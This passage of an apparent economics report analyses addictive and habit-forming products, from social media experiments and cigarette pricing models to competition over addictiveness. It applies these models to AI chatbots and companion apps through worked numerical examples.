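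Participants were only slightly naive. People in the control group underestimated their use over the next three weeks by about 6 minutes a day, or 4 percent, even though the researchers had just told them their recent use of the apps. From this, Allcott and colleagues estimate that people underestimate their own temptation by about a quarter. This is somewhat reassuring if O'Donoghue and Rabin are right that severe harm requires naivety, although a minority could be badly mistaken about themselves even when the average error is small.

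Using the apps less made people feel a little better. The payments raised a well-being index by 0.09 standard deviations. The limits raised it by 0.04, which could easily be chance. Participants mainly reported better concentration and less distraction, with no clear change in happiness, anxiety or depression.

### How 24 minutes becomes 31 percent

Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31 percent of the time people spend on these apps. The figure depends on a model, since limits did not cut any group's use by 31 percent in the experiment.

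In the main version of the model, people consider only today's satisfaction when deciding how much to use the apps, which fits their weak response to upcoming payments. Temptation, which the researchers measure in dollars per hour, increases use beyond the effect of the habit stock.

The payments show how strongly people respond to price. A price of $2.50 an hour cut use by 56 minutes a day, or 0.93 hours, so cutting it by a full hour would take a price of about 2.50 ÷ 0.93 = $2.68. The limits cut use by 24.3 minutes a day in their first three weeks. A price of 2.68 × 24.3/60 = $1.09 an hour would have had the same effect. That $1.09 is the estimate of temptation, and it corresponds to the 3.6 in Ruth's example. If the apps cost $1.09 an hour, people would use them about as much as they would choose to in advance.

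The slow return to normal after the payments shows how strong the habit is. The researchers calculate that one extra minute a day for three weeks leads to another 0.34 minutes a day in the next three weeks and 0.10 in the three weeks after that. Added up over all later periods, this comes to about 0.49 minutes. If temptation disappeared for good, use would fall by 24.3 minutes directly. The weaker habit would take off another 0.49 × 24.3 = 11.9 minutes, that reduction would weaken the habit further and take off 5.8 more, and so on. The total is

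24.3 ÷ (1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day

which is 31 percent of 153.

The experiment measured about half of this effect, and the other half comes from the model. The researchers point out a weakness in the modelled half. If the model were right, the limits should have worked better over time as people's habits faded. Instead, their effect shrank slightly, to 19 minutes a day in the last week. Perhaps people got tired of the limits, or habits respond differently to limits than to payments.

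Some other assumptions probably make the estimate too low. The model assumes that the limits removed all temptation, even though many participants could override them. Most of the alternative versions the researchers tried gave larger effects, as did reweighting the sample to resemble the American population. The model also assumes that demand is linear and that one person's use doesn't affect anyone else's. The 16 percent figure seems close to a measurement, while 31 percent seems a reasonable guess about the long run.

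In their 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues emphasize how much people differ. Self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. They estimate that these problems cost the average person about $4.62 over three weeks, close to the $4.20 that participants would pay for the limits. Across 254 million American users, the loss comes to $20.3 billion a year.

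By comparison, the brief cites estimates that a single platform gives Americans benefits worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year. People can overuse a product and still be much better off with it. The brief adds that short videos have become far more common since 2020 and that the experiment's results don't apply directly to anyone under 18.

### Using it because everyone else does

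Estimates of what a platform is worth to its users usually hold everyone else's use constant. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, argue that this can make a platform look valuable even when its users wish it didn't exist. If all of Ruth's friends arrange their parties on Instagram, she may pay to stay on it to avoid missing them, even though her friends would arrange the parties some other way if Instagram vanished.

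To test this, the economists asked more than 1,000 American college students how much money they would want to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The students had reason to answer honestly, because the economists might act on their answers. On average, users wanted $55 to give up TikTok while everyone else kept it, and $47 to give up Instagram. When they heard that the economists would also ask the other participants at their university to deactivate their accounts for money, they wanted $39 for TikTok and $37 for Instagram.

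The economists then asked about a deactivation that would cover every participating student, including the person answering. The average TikTok user was willing to pay $24 for this, and the average Instagram user $6. The economists define the value of using a platform as the value of having it exist minus the value of being a non-user while others use it. For TikTok, the value of using it is $55 = −$24 − (−$79), so being left out costs a user about $79 over four weeks. People who use TikTok to avoid that loss would look like satisfied customers in an ordinary survey.

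People who didn't use the platforms disliked them even more. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) report in *Product market traps in social media* that 83 percent of the students who didn't use TikTok would pay to have it switched off across their campus. Among users who wanted a platform gone, the most common reason they gave for staying on it was fear of missing out.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The campus-wide deactivation would go ahead only if two-thirds of the students at a university signed up, and students thought there was about a 45 percent chance of this for Instagram. Those who thought it more likely put an even lower value on the platform's existence, so doubts about the plan probably didn't create the result. The answers about TikTok are hard to reconcile, since 60 percent of its users put a negative value on its existence but only 33 percent said they would prefer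 a world without it.

A perfectly rational student with no self-control problem (a β of 1) can fall into this trap, because the harm comes from what other people do. A time limit can help someone with present bias, but a student who cuts her own use while her friends carry on will miss more of what they are doing. The two problems can also worsen each other. Allcott and colleagues point out that if one person's overuse draws in their friends, the friends will form habits of their own.

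### A chatbot used alone

The trap depends on non-users being worse off when other people use the product. Ruth can talk to a companion app alone, and she wouldn't miss a party by deleting it. In this respect, a chatbot is more like the map apps that Bursztyn and colleagues used as a comparison. Only 5 percent of respondents said they would prefer a world without map apps, and the researchers found no sign of a trap.

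Some exceptions are likely. If most of Ruth's classmates use a chatbot to write better essays and the teacher grades on a curve, she may feel she has to use one too, and all of them might prefer that nobody did. If her friends start spending their evenings with companion apps, she will have fewer people to go out with, and a companion app will look more attractive to her. In both cases, people could be in a collective trap even though each uses the chatbot alone. These are guesses from the theory, and a version of the campus experiment could check them by asking students what they would pay for their whole class to go without chatbots for a month.

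For most private use of chatbots, though, the internality is the more relevant problem. Researchers could measure it by adapting the payments and limits from the social media experiment. They would have to track every chatbot a person uses, because someone paid to avoid one could switch to another. They would also have to separate habit from skill. If an office worker uses a chatbot less after three weeks of payments, she may have lost the habit, or she may have forgotten how to get good answers. The company would have to keep the chatbot the same throughout the experiment. The 31 percent figure comes from six kinds of phone app in 2020, so it can't replace this measurement.

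Allcott and colleagues also suggest a way to judge individual features. A feature is addictive, rather than merely engaging, if people would choose in advance not to have it but use it anyway when it is there. Suppose a chatbot ends every reply with a question, and this makes people chat for ten minutes longer each night. The company could ask a random group of users each morning whether they want the questions that evening. If most say yes, the extra ten minutes are probably a benefit. If most say no, but still chat for longer on nights when the questions appear, the questions are addictive in this sense.

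## When does it pay a seller to create a habit?

Suppose it costs a company $2 to serve Ruth with a companion app in each of two periods. As a new user, she will pay $1. If she uses the app in the first period, she will be hooked in the second and pay $6. A company that ignored habits would turn her away at the start, because serving her would lose $1. A company that understands habits will accept that loss as an investment, since it will make $4 from her in the second period and $3 in total.

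In the part of *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction* that deals with monopoly, Becker, Grossman and Murphy work out how far a single seller should take this. In a two-period model, the seller does best when

MR₁ = c₁ − (p₂ − c₂) × (extra later sales per extra sale now)

Here MR₁ is the income from one more sale now, after allowing for the lower price needed to make it. The costs in the two periods are c₁ and c₂, and p₂ is the later price. Suppose an hour costs $2 to serve, an hour sold later brings a $4 profit margin, and each extra hour sold now leads to 0.4 extra hours later. The seller should act as if the hour cost $2 − 0.4 × $4 = $0.40. If its best price is normally twice its cost, the price falls from $4 to $0.80, well below the $2 the hour costs to serve.

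The discount grows with the strength of the habit and the profit margin on later sales, but shrinks if the seller expects demand to decline. The three economists use this to explain how cigarette companies could raise prices and earn large profits in the 1980s while smoking declined. New smokers had become a worse investment, so the companies had less reason to keep prices low. By the same logic, an AI company that expects its users to leave for a better model next year has little reason to subsidize their habits. A low price doesn't prove that a company is trying to create a habit, since the company may simply expect its costs to fall.

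### Users who see the price rise coming

Ruth will pay $6 in the second period if an evening with the app is worth $6 more to her than an evening without it. This is true whether the habit has made evenings with the app better or evenings without it worse. The table shows three possibilities, in dollars, for a naive user who pays $1 in the first period and $6 in the second. The value of an evening to someone who never started using the app is set at zero.

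| Habit | Second evening with the app | Second evening without it | Ruth's net gain | Seller's profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 6 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Mixed | 4 | −2 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| Harmful | 2 | −4 | −4 | 3 | −1 |

The seller earns $3 in every row, so its profits can't tell anyone which kind of habit it has created.

A sophisticated Ruth would accept the useful habit on the same terms. She would refuse the harmful one unless the company paid her $3 to start, and the company would lose money at that price.

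With a mixed habit, a company can lose a customer even though the app is worth more to her than it costs to provide. Ruth knows that the company will charge her $6 once she is hooked, so she will start only if it pays her $1. Companies are wary of paying for sign-ups, because people open accounts just to collect the money. If the company can't set a price below zero, she stays away. It could attract her by promising to charge no more than $4 in the second period. She would then pay $1 in the first period and $4 in the second, and the company would earn $1. But she also knows that the company could make another $2 by breaking the promise once she was hooked.

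Nakamura and Steinsson (2011), in *Price Setting in Forward-Looking Customer Markets*, study how a seller sets prices when customers form habits in its particular product. Demand today depends on the prices that customers expect later. A seller that can't commit to future prices charges more than is good for its own profits, because customers expect high prices later and buy less now. If it deals with the same customers repeatedly, it can do better by keeping its price steady, since one increase would lead them to expect further increases. When customers can't observe its costs, the seller does best with a price cap, which still lets it hold sales. Nakamura and Steinsson give the example of a web-hosting company that promised "Same Price. Forever." They acknowledge that such anecdotes are far from conclusive, but they also cite a survey in which 64.5 percent of firms reported having unwritten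 agreements with their customers.

A price cap would protect a chatbot user less than it would protect a web-hosting customer. A company could keep its subscription at $20 a month and still profit more from hooked users by showing them more advertisements or tightening their message limits. It could also redesign the product to strengthen the habit.

Binding agreements can also hurt people who don't understand what they are agreeing to. *Cigarette Taxes with Endogenous Addictiveness* notes that a producer would have more scope to profit from naive consumers if both sides could commit in advance.

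### Does a single seller sell too much or too little?

A monopolist usually sells less than competing firms would, to keep its price up. A habit-forming product can give it a reason to sell more, because extra sales now increase later demand.

*Monopoly and competition in addictive markets* (Murray, 1984) showed that a monopolist of a beneficially addictive product will sell more than it would if it considered only present revenue and cost. It may even sell so much that the last sale reduces its present revenue. With a harmfully addictive product, it will sell less. This seems to conflict with the harmful habit in the table, which is a good investment for the seller. Part of the difference probably comes from how the models define addiction. A seller gains from a habit when past use raises the amount people will pay later. A harmful product can lower that amount by leaving people too ill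 to enjoy more of it, or raise it by making going without unbearable.

Driskill and McCafferty's *Monopoly and Oligopoly Provision of Addictive Goods* (2001) studies markets where one or a few sellers serve the rational users from Becker and Murphy's model. The long-run outcomes vary widely with the parameter values. In some, the sellers produce more than the efficient amount or charge less than marginal cost (the cost of the last unit).

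It is easier to see how this can happen in a later paper. Driskill (2014), in *Monopoly and oligopoly supply of a good with dynamic network externalities*, reused the sellers from the 2001 model for a product that becomes more valuable as more people own it. The stock of owners plays the part that the habit stock plays for an addictive product. If a seller can commit to its future output, long-run sales are

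competitive firms: M / (b + c − G)

monopolist: M / (2b + c − 2G)

M is the most any buyer would pay, ignoring the stock, minus the cost of the first unit. Each extra unit sold lowers the price people will pay by b and raises the cost of producing a unit by c. G is how much a lasting increase in sales raises the price people will pay by enlarging the stock.

Let M be 10, b be 1 and c be 2. When G is zero, competitive firms sell 3.3 units and the monopolist sells 2.5, which is the usual textbook result. When G is 1, competitive firms and the monopolist both sell 5. When G is 1.5, competitive firms sell 6.7 and the monopolist sells 10. The monopolist's price is then $15 above the cost of its first unit, but its last unit costs $20 more than the first, so it loses $5 on the last unit. It still makes a profit overall because the earlier units cost less to produce and the large stock has raised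 the price of every unit. Driskill finds that a monopolist can outsell competitive firms even without the power to commit.

This explanation for lasting low prices works only if costs per answer rise with output. If a chatbot's millionth answer costs as much as its first, a company that always charges less than an answer costs will always lose money, so only a temporary discount makes sense.

Driskill and McCafferty also found that market power can be a disadvantage. In Driskill's version, a monopoly doesn't always earn the highest total profit for the industry. This is likely because buyers have more reason to trust several rivals than one company to keep prices down later, so they are more willing to start using the product when there is competition.

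### Charging people who misjudge themselves

Everyone in those models foresees the habit. Triviza (2024), in *Optimal pricing scheme for addictive goods*, studies what a seller should charge customers who don't foresee it. In the model, a customer signs a contract and then has two chances to use the product. The contract sets a fixed fee, a price for the first unit and a price for the second. Using the first unit makes the second more attractive and makes going without it unpleasant.

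The seller offers a sophisticated customer a two-part tariff, a fixed fee plus a constant price per unit. It charges its cost for each unit, which makes the contract as valuable as possible to her, and takes all of that value through the fee.

Now suppose Ruth is naive. She thinks there is a 20 percent chance that she will want a second unit after the first, but the true chance is 60 percent. If the seller raises the price of the second unit to 10 cents above cost, she expects to pay 2 cents more, so the seller has to cut the fee by 2 cents to keep her. But it will collect an average of 6 cents more from the higher price. It can keep raising the price until the sales it loses outweigh the gain. With a sophisticated customer, it would have to cut the fee by the full 6 cents, so raising the price would earn it nothing.

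Ruth can see both prices, though, so a high price for the second unit makes her more reluctant to use the first. The seller therefore offers the first unit below cost. Triviza calls the result a "bargain then rip-off" contract and compares it with mobile phone plans that have a monthly fee, a cheap allowance and a high charge for going over it. An AI subscription could easily take the same form, with an allowance of messages instead of minutes.

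The same price list harms some naive users and not others. If the extra pleasure from the habit outweighs the damage, Ruth undervalues the contract when she signs it. The seller can't charge in advance for pleasure she doesn't expect, so she ends up better off than she thought she would. The people who lose are those who would have enjoyed the product but never sign up. If the damage outweighs the pleasure, she overvalues the contract and pays more than it is worth to her.

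When a seller can't tell naive customers from sophisticated ones and the habit is mostly pleasant, the seller offers both contracts. The naive contract attracts sophisticated customers because its fee doesn't charge for the pleasure that naive customers fail to expect. To keep sophisticated customers from choosing it, the seller cuts the fee on the sophisticated contract and raises the unit prices on the naive one. Sophisticated customers therefore gain from the presence of naive customers, and the naive customers lose.

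*Contract Design and Self Control* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2004) studies a different mistake. Its customers have present bias, and the naive ones overestimate their own willpower. A seller should then charge more than cost for things that are pleasant now and harmful later, and less than cost for things that take effort now and bring benefits later. Suppose Ruth expects to have five late-night chats a month but has twenty. If the seller charges 10 cents more per chat, it has to take 50 cents off her monthly fee, but it collects an extra $2 from the chats. Now suppose she expects to practise Portuguese twenty times a month but manages only five. If the seller charges 10 cents less per session, it can add $2 to the monthly fee, and the discount costs it only 50 cents.

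For both kinds of product, DellaVigna and Malmendier predict that sellers will make it hard to switch and will put charges late in the contract, because customers underestimate how likely they are to renew. They find that these predictions match real contracts in several industries, including credit cards, gambling, health clubs and mobile phones. Like Triviza, they find that the harm depends on naivety, since present bias makes customers worse off only if they don't know they have it.

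The two theories predict different pricing for a companion app. If Ruth misjudges her willpower, the seller should charge more than cost from the first message. If she misjudges how the app will change her tastes, the seller should make early messages cheap and later ones expensive. A free allowance followed by a charge fits the second theory better, but an honest company would also offer this to people who want to try the product.

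### When rivals compete for new users

Suppose several companies can hook Ruth, and each knows she will bring in $4 of profit once hooked. They will bid for her until the first price falls to minus $2, meaning a free service and a $2 gift. The winner loses $4 on her in the first period and earns it back in the second. It makes no overall profit, but Ruth is still hooked and still pays $6 in the second period. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007) describes the same pattern in markets where customers find it hard to switch sellers. Sellers in these markets have power over their existing customers, so they compete to win customers early through introductory offers and price wars.

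Under competition, Ruth gets the $3 that a single seller would have kept. As the last column of the table shows, she now gains $3 from the useful habit and $1 from the mixed one, and loses $1 on the harmful one. She is better off than under monopoly in every case, but the companies can't afford a gift large enough to make the harmful habit worth having. Triviza likewise finds that if a monopolist can already tell which customers are naive, perfect competition lowers only the fixed fee, leaving the low price of the first unit and the high price of the second unchanged. These results assume that the product is fixed, and companies that can redesign it have other ways to compete.

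To profit from habits in this way, a company has to charge new and old users differently. Suppose 100 new users arrive each period and stay for two periods. At a single price above $1, nobody new signs up, so soon nobody is hooked. At $1 or less, the company loses money on everyone. Rudanko (2025), in *Price Setting with Customer Capital*, finds that firms offer newcomers teaser prices when they can tell them apart from existing customers, but hold temporary sales when they must charge everyone the same. A chatbot company can usually tell who is new because its users have accounts. Even if it couldn't, a free daily allowance would partly separate the two groups, since hooked users are more likely to use it up.

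### A habit for one brand or for the whole category

All of this assumes that once Ruth is hooked, she has to buy from the company that hooked her. If any chatbot can satisfy her craving for late-night conversation, rival companies will offer it to her at their cost of $2. The first company can't charge more than that, so it never recovers the $1 it lost on her at the start. The formula from *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction* also implies that a seller has no reason to offer an early discount when the later price equals cost.

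Most real cases probably lie in between. Suppose moving to another company would cost Ruth k dollars, counting both money and trouble. Her first company can then charge her up to 2 + k dollars in the second period, with a ceiling of $6. If k is $3, she pays $5 in the second period, and competition for new users pushes the first price down to minus $1. If k is 50 cents, the first price can't fall below $1.50, which is more than she will pay, so she never starts. In this example, companies will create the habit only if k is at least $1.

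A large company may be an exception. Suppose there are only a few companies and they don't undercut each other, so hooked users pay $6 at any of them. A company that expects to serve a share s of these users will later earn an average of 4s dollars for each new user it hooks now. The $1 loss is therefore worth taking if its share is above a quarter, even though the rest of the users it hooks will go to rivals.

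Easy switching can also prevent good habits. If Ruth is naive and the habit would be useful, she won't pay $2 to start and no company will subsidize her, so she misses a $3 gain. If she is sophisticated, she will pay the full $2 in each period to acquire the useful habit or the mixed one, and turn down the harmful one. When users have foresight and can switch freely, they form only the habits that are worth their cost.

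### Memory, personas and chat history

A chatbot that remembers its users can turn a habit of using chatbots into a habit of using one company's chatbot. Any companion app could satisfy Ruth's habitual wish to talk to someone at 11:00 at night, but her attachment to a character called Marco, who remembers her mother's illness and teases her about her cooking, gives her a reason to stay with one company.

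Some of what ties her to Marco would be easier to move than the rest. The saved facts about her are a short text that she could paste into another chatbot. Years of chat history are useful elsewhere only if the first company lets her export them and the second can use them. Marco's personality is the hardest to move because it depends partly on the model that writes his replies. Another model given the same description might produce a noticeably different Marco. So k is probably lower for someone who uses an assistant to draft emails than for someone with a companion. An agent may be hard to replace for other reasons, such as the accounts it can access and the tasks it hasn't finished.

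Memory also makes a chatbot more useful, so offering it is weak evidence about a company's motives. Whether the company lets users export their memories is stronger evidence. Farrell and Klemperer argue that incompatibility is often more profitable, especially for dominant firms, even when it is inefficient, and that firms probably choose it too often. This predicts that nearly every chatbot company will want to make memories easy to import, but that the market leader will be the least eager to let users export them. A small rival's import tool would therefore be weak evidence that switching is easy, because it can import only what the leader releases.

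Keeping several chatbots on one phone lowers k in one respect, because Ruth can try a rival for an evening without leaving Marco. But if she tells most things to one chatbot, it will have more information about her than the others have, and she may return to it.

The theory doesn't specify how large k is for chatbots, but researchers could measure it by asking users how much they would have to be paid to switch to a rival for a month. If a random half of them could take their saved memory and chat history along, the difference between the two groups' answers would show how much of k comes from those records. Outages would help to separate the two kinds of habit. If Marco went offline, Ruth's habit would be mostly for the category if she opened another companion app five minutes later, and mostly for Marco if she kept reloading the page until he came back.

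## Does competition make products more or less addictive?

Companies can compete for Ruth's evenings by changing a chatbot's design as well as its price. Competition might lead one company to drop the nightly notification that annoys her, so that she is happier to keep the app. It might lead another to send two a night, so that she spends more of her evening with its chatbot and less with a rival's.

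In *Addictive Platforms*, Ichihashi and Kim (2022) built a model to study whether competition makes products such as social media and video games more or less addictive. Their companies earn money only from the time people spend on the products, as advertising-funded companies do. Each company chooses how addictive to make its product. In the model, making a product more addictive lowers the value of joining but raises the pull of each further minute.

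### Getting people to join and getting them to stay

Each company first picks its addictiveness, d. The user sees these choices, decides which apps to join, and divides her time among them. She has at most A hours to give, and her payoff is

u(a₁, d₁) + u(a₂, d₂) + … − C(a₁ + a₂ + …)

Here a₁ is the time she spends on the first app, u is the benefit she gets from an app, and C is the value of whatever else she could have done with her time. If she joins no app, her payoff is zero. Each company's earnings depend on how many hours she spends on its app.

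In the example that Ichihashi and Kim plot,

u(a, d) = 1 − e^(−(a − d)) and C(a) = 0.5a

so the first d hours only bring her back to zero. If d is 0.1, Ruth needs six minutes with the app each evening just to get as much from it as if she had never signed up. Ichihashi and Kim show that a habit can produce this pattern, because early use sets a standard that later use has to reach. It is a kind of tolerance. And since she starts from further behind, one more minute is always worth more to her on the more addictive app.

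Ruth foresees all this when she decides whether to sign up, but once she has joined, she uses the app as much as it tempts her to. Ichihashi and Kim say their model suits people who stay off an app because they know it would hook them, but not people who can join and then use it cautiously.

Competition pushes addictiveness down because Ruth can refuse a bad app and still have a decent one, but it also raises it through business stealing, where a company gains her time by taking it from a rival. Suppose she has 36 minutes and two apps with d at zero, so she spends 18 minutes on each. If one company raises its app's d to 0.07, she spends about 20 minutes on that app and about 16 on the other. The second company then does the same, and she goes back to spending 18 minutes on each app, though both are now worse.

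Ichihashi and Kim prove that rivals will keep doing this until Ruth is indifferent between using all the apps and dropping one of them. With two or more rivals, d always ends up above zero, even when no design could increase her total time on the apps.

A company with no competitors can't take Ruth's time from another app, so it makes its own app more addictive only if that would get her to spend more of her free time on it. It stops once she is spending all her free time on the app, or earlier if making it more addictive would lead her to delete it. The more free time she has, the more addictive the app will be, up to the point where she gets no benefit from it.

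### Thirty-six minutes or an hour

Suppose Ruth has 36 minutes free each evening, so A is 0.6. In the example, she would like to spend about 42 minutes with a non-addictive chatbot, so she uses all 36, and a single company has no reason to raise d. Her surplus, her payoff minus the cost of her time, is 1 − e^(−0.6) − 0.3 = 0.151.

With two rivals, d rises until both apps together are worth no more to her than one alone:

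2(1 − e^(d − 0.3)) = 1 − e^(d − 0.6)

This gives a d of about 0.070 and a surplus of 0.112. Ruth is worse off with two chatbots to choose from than with one.

If she has an hour instead, she would leave a single company's chatbot after 42 minutes if d were zero, so the company raises d to 0.307, which is just enough to keep her for the full hour. The app is then worth no more to her than the time it takes, so her surplus is zero. When two companies compete, each raises d only to about 0.163, because she would drop one of them if they went further. This leaves her a surplus of 0.072. So competition hurts her when she has 36 minutes but helps her when she has 60, and the effect switches at about 49 minutes.

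The same formulas give results for other kinds of market.

| Market | d, 36 minutes | Surplus, 36 minutes | d, 60 minutes | Surplus, 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One app | 0 | 0.151 | 0.307 | 0 |
| Two rivals | 0.070 | 0.112 | 0.163 | 0.072 |
| Three rivals | 0.026 | 0.180 | 0.066 | 0.205 |
| Two apps with one owner | 0 | 0.218 | 0 | 0.287 |
| Two rivals, but Ruth can join only one | 0 | 0.151 | 0 | 0.153 |
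| Two rivals that charge a fixed price | 0 | 0.084 | 0 | 0.020 |

A third company helps Ruth in both cases. Each app now adds less to what she gets from the others, so she is quicker to drop one that annoys her, and she also enjoys the variety. In this example, going from one company to two can hurt her, but adding a third then leaves her better off than she was with one.

Going from one app to two rivals gives Ruth a second app as well as competition. To separate the two effects, Ichihashi and Kim also compare the rivals with a single owner who offers the same two apps as a bundle. This owner gains nothing by moving Ruth's minutes from one app to the other. Ruth would spend her whole hour on the two apps even if they were harmless, so the owner leaves d at zero. Her surplus is then 0.287, four times what she gets with the rivals.

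Ichihashi and Kim prove that a common owner is better for users than rivals when time is scarce and, under a further condition, when there are many apps. When time is plentiful, rivals are at least as good. In this example, rivals are never better for Ruth than the common owner, and they tie only when she has two hours or more. In this model, breaking up a company that owned two chatbots could make both more addictive.

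With 36 minutes to win, a single company would get all of them at any d up to about 0.24, so it gains nothing by choosing one value in that range over another. The model assumes it chooses zero. If it chose 0.24 instead, Ruth's surplus would be zero and competition would look good by comparison. The assumption is more reasonable if making a product more addictive costs money, because a company then won't pay for addictiveness that brings in no extra time.

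The cost of making products addictive also strengthens the case against competition. If that cost is high enough, rivals choose more addictiveness than a common owner would, however much time users have. The common owner spends money on it only to increase Ruth's total time, while a rival also spends to take minutes from other companies. All the companies would then earn more under an agreed cap on addictiveness. The cost probably varies a lot for chatbots. A nightly notification is nearly free, but a personality that people can't stop talking to may take a lot of training and testing.

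### When rivals leave addictiveness alone

If Ruth could join only one app, which economists call single-homing, both rivals would set d at zero, because a company with a slightly more addictive app would lose all her time instead of gaining a few minutes of it. With an hour to spend, she would have a surplus of 0.153, about twice what she gets when she can use both apps, so being able to use several services (multi-homing) makes her worse off here.

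Something similar should happen if two chatbots are nearly identical. In Ichihashi and Kim's model, rival apps can be somewhat addictive without losing Ruth only because each offers her something the other doesn't. If the second chatbot added nothing to the first, she would drop whichever was more addictive. A company that offers a character like Marco, who knows about her mother's illness, can make its chatbot more addictive without losing her.

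General assistants may be fairly close substitutes. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of chatbot users, found that average satisfaction with Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek was between 3.78 and 3.80 on a five-point scale. But people can be equally satisfied with products that are good at different things, and Claude's users in the survey rated it especially highly for technical tasks.

The model's prediction also depends on the kind of feature the companies compete over. Better answers make Ruth more willing to join a chatbot and also give her a reason to spend more of her time on it. When a feature does both, Ichihashi and Kim find that rivals offer higher quality than a common owner would, no matter how scarce time is.

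It isn't always obvious which kind a feature is. Flattery might make people like a chatbot more, or it might annoy them and still keep them talking. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants used a chatbot without knowing which model it was, then said whether they wanted the same one for a future task. The researchers acted on this choice for some of them. Participants disliked a more sycophantic version, which agreed with them more than the baseline model did. They also chose GPT-5.2 for the next task 5.6 percentage points more often than the older GPT-4o.

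This looks like the force that pushes addictiveness down, since a company that added more flattery would lose customers. The researchers note that it is consistent with AI companies having already matched their models to users' taste. But choosing a chatbot for the next task corresponds to joining, so it doesn't show whether flattery also keeps people chatting longer, the effect that makes business stealing profitable. Testing that would require letting people chat for as long as they liked and timing them.

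Competition looks even better when people choose a service for each question. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (2026) models an AI service that can include advertisements in its answers and a user who can take each query elsewhere. The better the alternatives, the more often the service does best by leaving the advertisements out. Someone who has two chatbots on her phone, and asks one about a rash and the other about a tax form, is still single-homing because each question goes to only one of them.

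### Fixed prices and free apps

Companies that earn only a fixed price gain nothing from extra minutes, so they set d at zero. In the table, Ruth is nevertheless worse off with these companies.

With 36 minutes to spend, Ruth would get a surplus of 0.218 from two harmless apps before paying for them, and 0.151 from one. Each company can therefore charge 0.067, the amount its app adds, and she keeps 0.084. The free, somewhat addictive rivals give her 0.112. They have to give her more because they are addictive. If she drops one, the minutes she saves are worth a lot to her on the other, so her threat to quit is strong.

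Ichihashi and Kim prove this for the case where time has no other use, and in their example it also holds when time does have other uses. The result doesn't mean that society gains from free apps, because the price Ruth pays is money someone else receives, while addictiveness destroys value that nobody gets. The result also assumes that Ruth knew what she was joining.

### Users who don't see the harm coming

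In the model, a company limits how addictive its app is only because Ruth would refuse one that was too addictive. Ichihashi and Kim leave out most of the biases that economists connect with addiction. If Ruth were naive and judged every app as if d were zero, she would join whatever looked good, and a company would lose no customers by making its app more addictive.

If Ruth had an hour to spend, a single company would still stop raising d at 0.307, because she would already be giving it the whole hour. Rivals would keep raising d to take a few more minutes from each other, until the expense put them off or Ruth learned from experience. So a naive Ruth would do worse under competition whether she had 36 minutes to spend or an hour.

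A company may not profit from warning a rival's customers about charges they don't expect, as Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson (2006) explain in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*. Suppose it costs $5 a month to serve a customer named Ruth. Most companies charge her $1 and make another $4 from late-night messages that she doesn't expect to send. An honest company charges a flat $5 and warns her about the late-night charges. Once she knows, she can stay on the $1 plan and set her phone to lock at 11:00, an inconvenience she would pay $1 to avoid. That costs her $2 in all, so she has no reason to switch to the $5 plan. The honest company gains nothing from the warning, and her old company now loses money on her.

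This argument works only if Ruth can protect herself once she knows about the charges. If she still can't stop at 11:00, she pays $5 on the cheap plan and loses sleep, so she should switch to the honest company. The argument is therefore weaker for products that people can't resist even when they understand them, provided they believe a competitor's warning.

In *Inferior Products and Profitable Deception*, Paul Heidhues, Botond Kőszegi and Takeshi Murooka (2017) give a different reason why companies stay silent. In their model, companies can't cut the visible price below some floor. Suppose the floor is zero, the chatbot is free, serving Ruth costs $2, and the company gets $5 from her in ways she doesn't notice. Each company makes $3 per customer, and competition can't reduce that profit because no company can set a price below zero.

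If the chatbot is really worth $10 to her, a company can reveal the hidden $5, charge just under $5 in total, and take all of its rivals' customers. With enough companies, one will do this. But if the chatbot is really worth only $1 to her, she will pay at most $1 once she knows about the hidden cost, and serving her costs $2. A company that warned her would lose all its customers, and so would its rivals. No company wants that, however many there are, so deception is least likely to be exposed when the product is worth less than it costs to provide.

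The three economists also find that a better alternative can make the deception more likely to last. Careful customers switch to the better product, and the companies selling the worse one are left with customers who don't understand what it costs them.

Bhargava (2023), in *If It's Enraging, it is Engaging*, models a similar split between a free, addictive platform and a paid one with no addictive design. Some share κ of users like the free platform more as it becomes more addictive, and the rest like it less, to varying degrees. If the two are equally good otherwise and everyone uses one of them, Bhargava's formulas imply that the paid platform, at its most profitable price, will win a share of

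(1 − κ)/2

If κ, the share of people drawn to addictive design, is 30 percent, the free platform keeps all of them and half of everyone else. The remaining 35 percent pay. Making the free platform more addictive doesn't change the paid platform's share, but it lets the paid platform charge more, so the paid platform has no interest in its rival becoming less addictive.

Bhargava counts the pull some users feel as a benefit to them, so the model can't be used to measure how much harm they suffer. In the model, the paid platform also struggles when people want to be where their friends are. That should matter less for chatbots, since a user can talk to one alone. An honest paid chatbot therefore seems likely to survive, though it may not help the people who most need it.

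### How many chatbots do people use?

Most Americans who use chatbot apps on their phones use only one regularly. Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 86 percent did so in the second quarter of 2026, while 11 percent used two and 3 percent three or more, counting only apps that a person opened at least five times in a month. *Gen AI Chatbots* (Blacker 2026), which used a looser count from earlier in the year, found that about 20 percent used two or more.

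Surveys that also cover computers find more overlap. For *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026 and found that about half used chatbots. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026), which draws on the same survey, reports that 44 percent used ChatGPT and 24 percent used Gemini. If half of adults use chatbots, at least 18 percent of adults must use both, which is more than a third of chatbot users.

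Ipsos (2026) asked 2,021 American adults in March which AI services they had used in the past week. Users averaged about 1.7 services each. But only 39 percent of the Gemini users had opened Gemini to type a question, while 47 percent had seen an AI answer at the top of a Google search, which is hardly a decision to use a chatbot. *Beyond Benchmarks* found that 82 percent of its respondents had used at least two chatbots in six months, but the sample was small and unusually technical.

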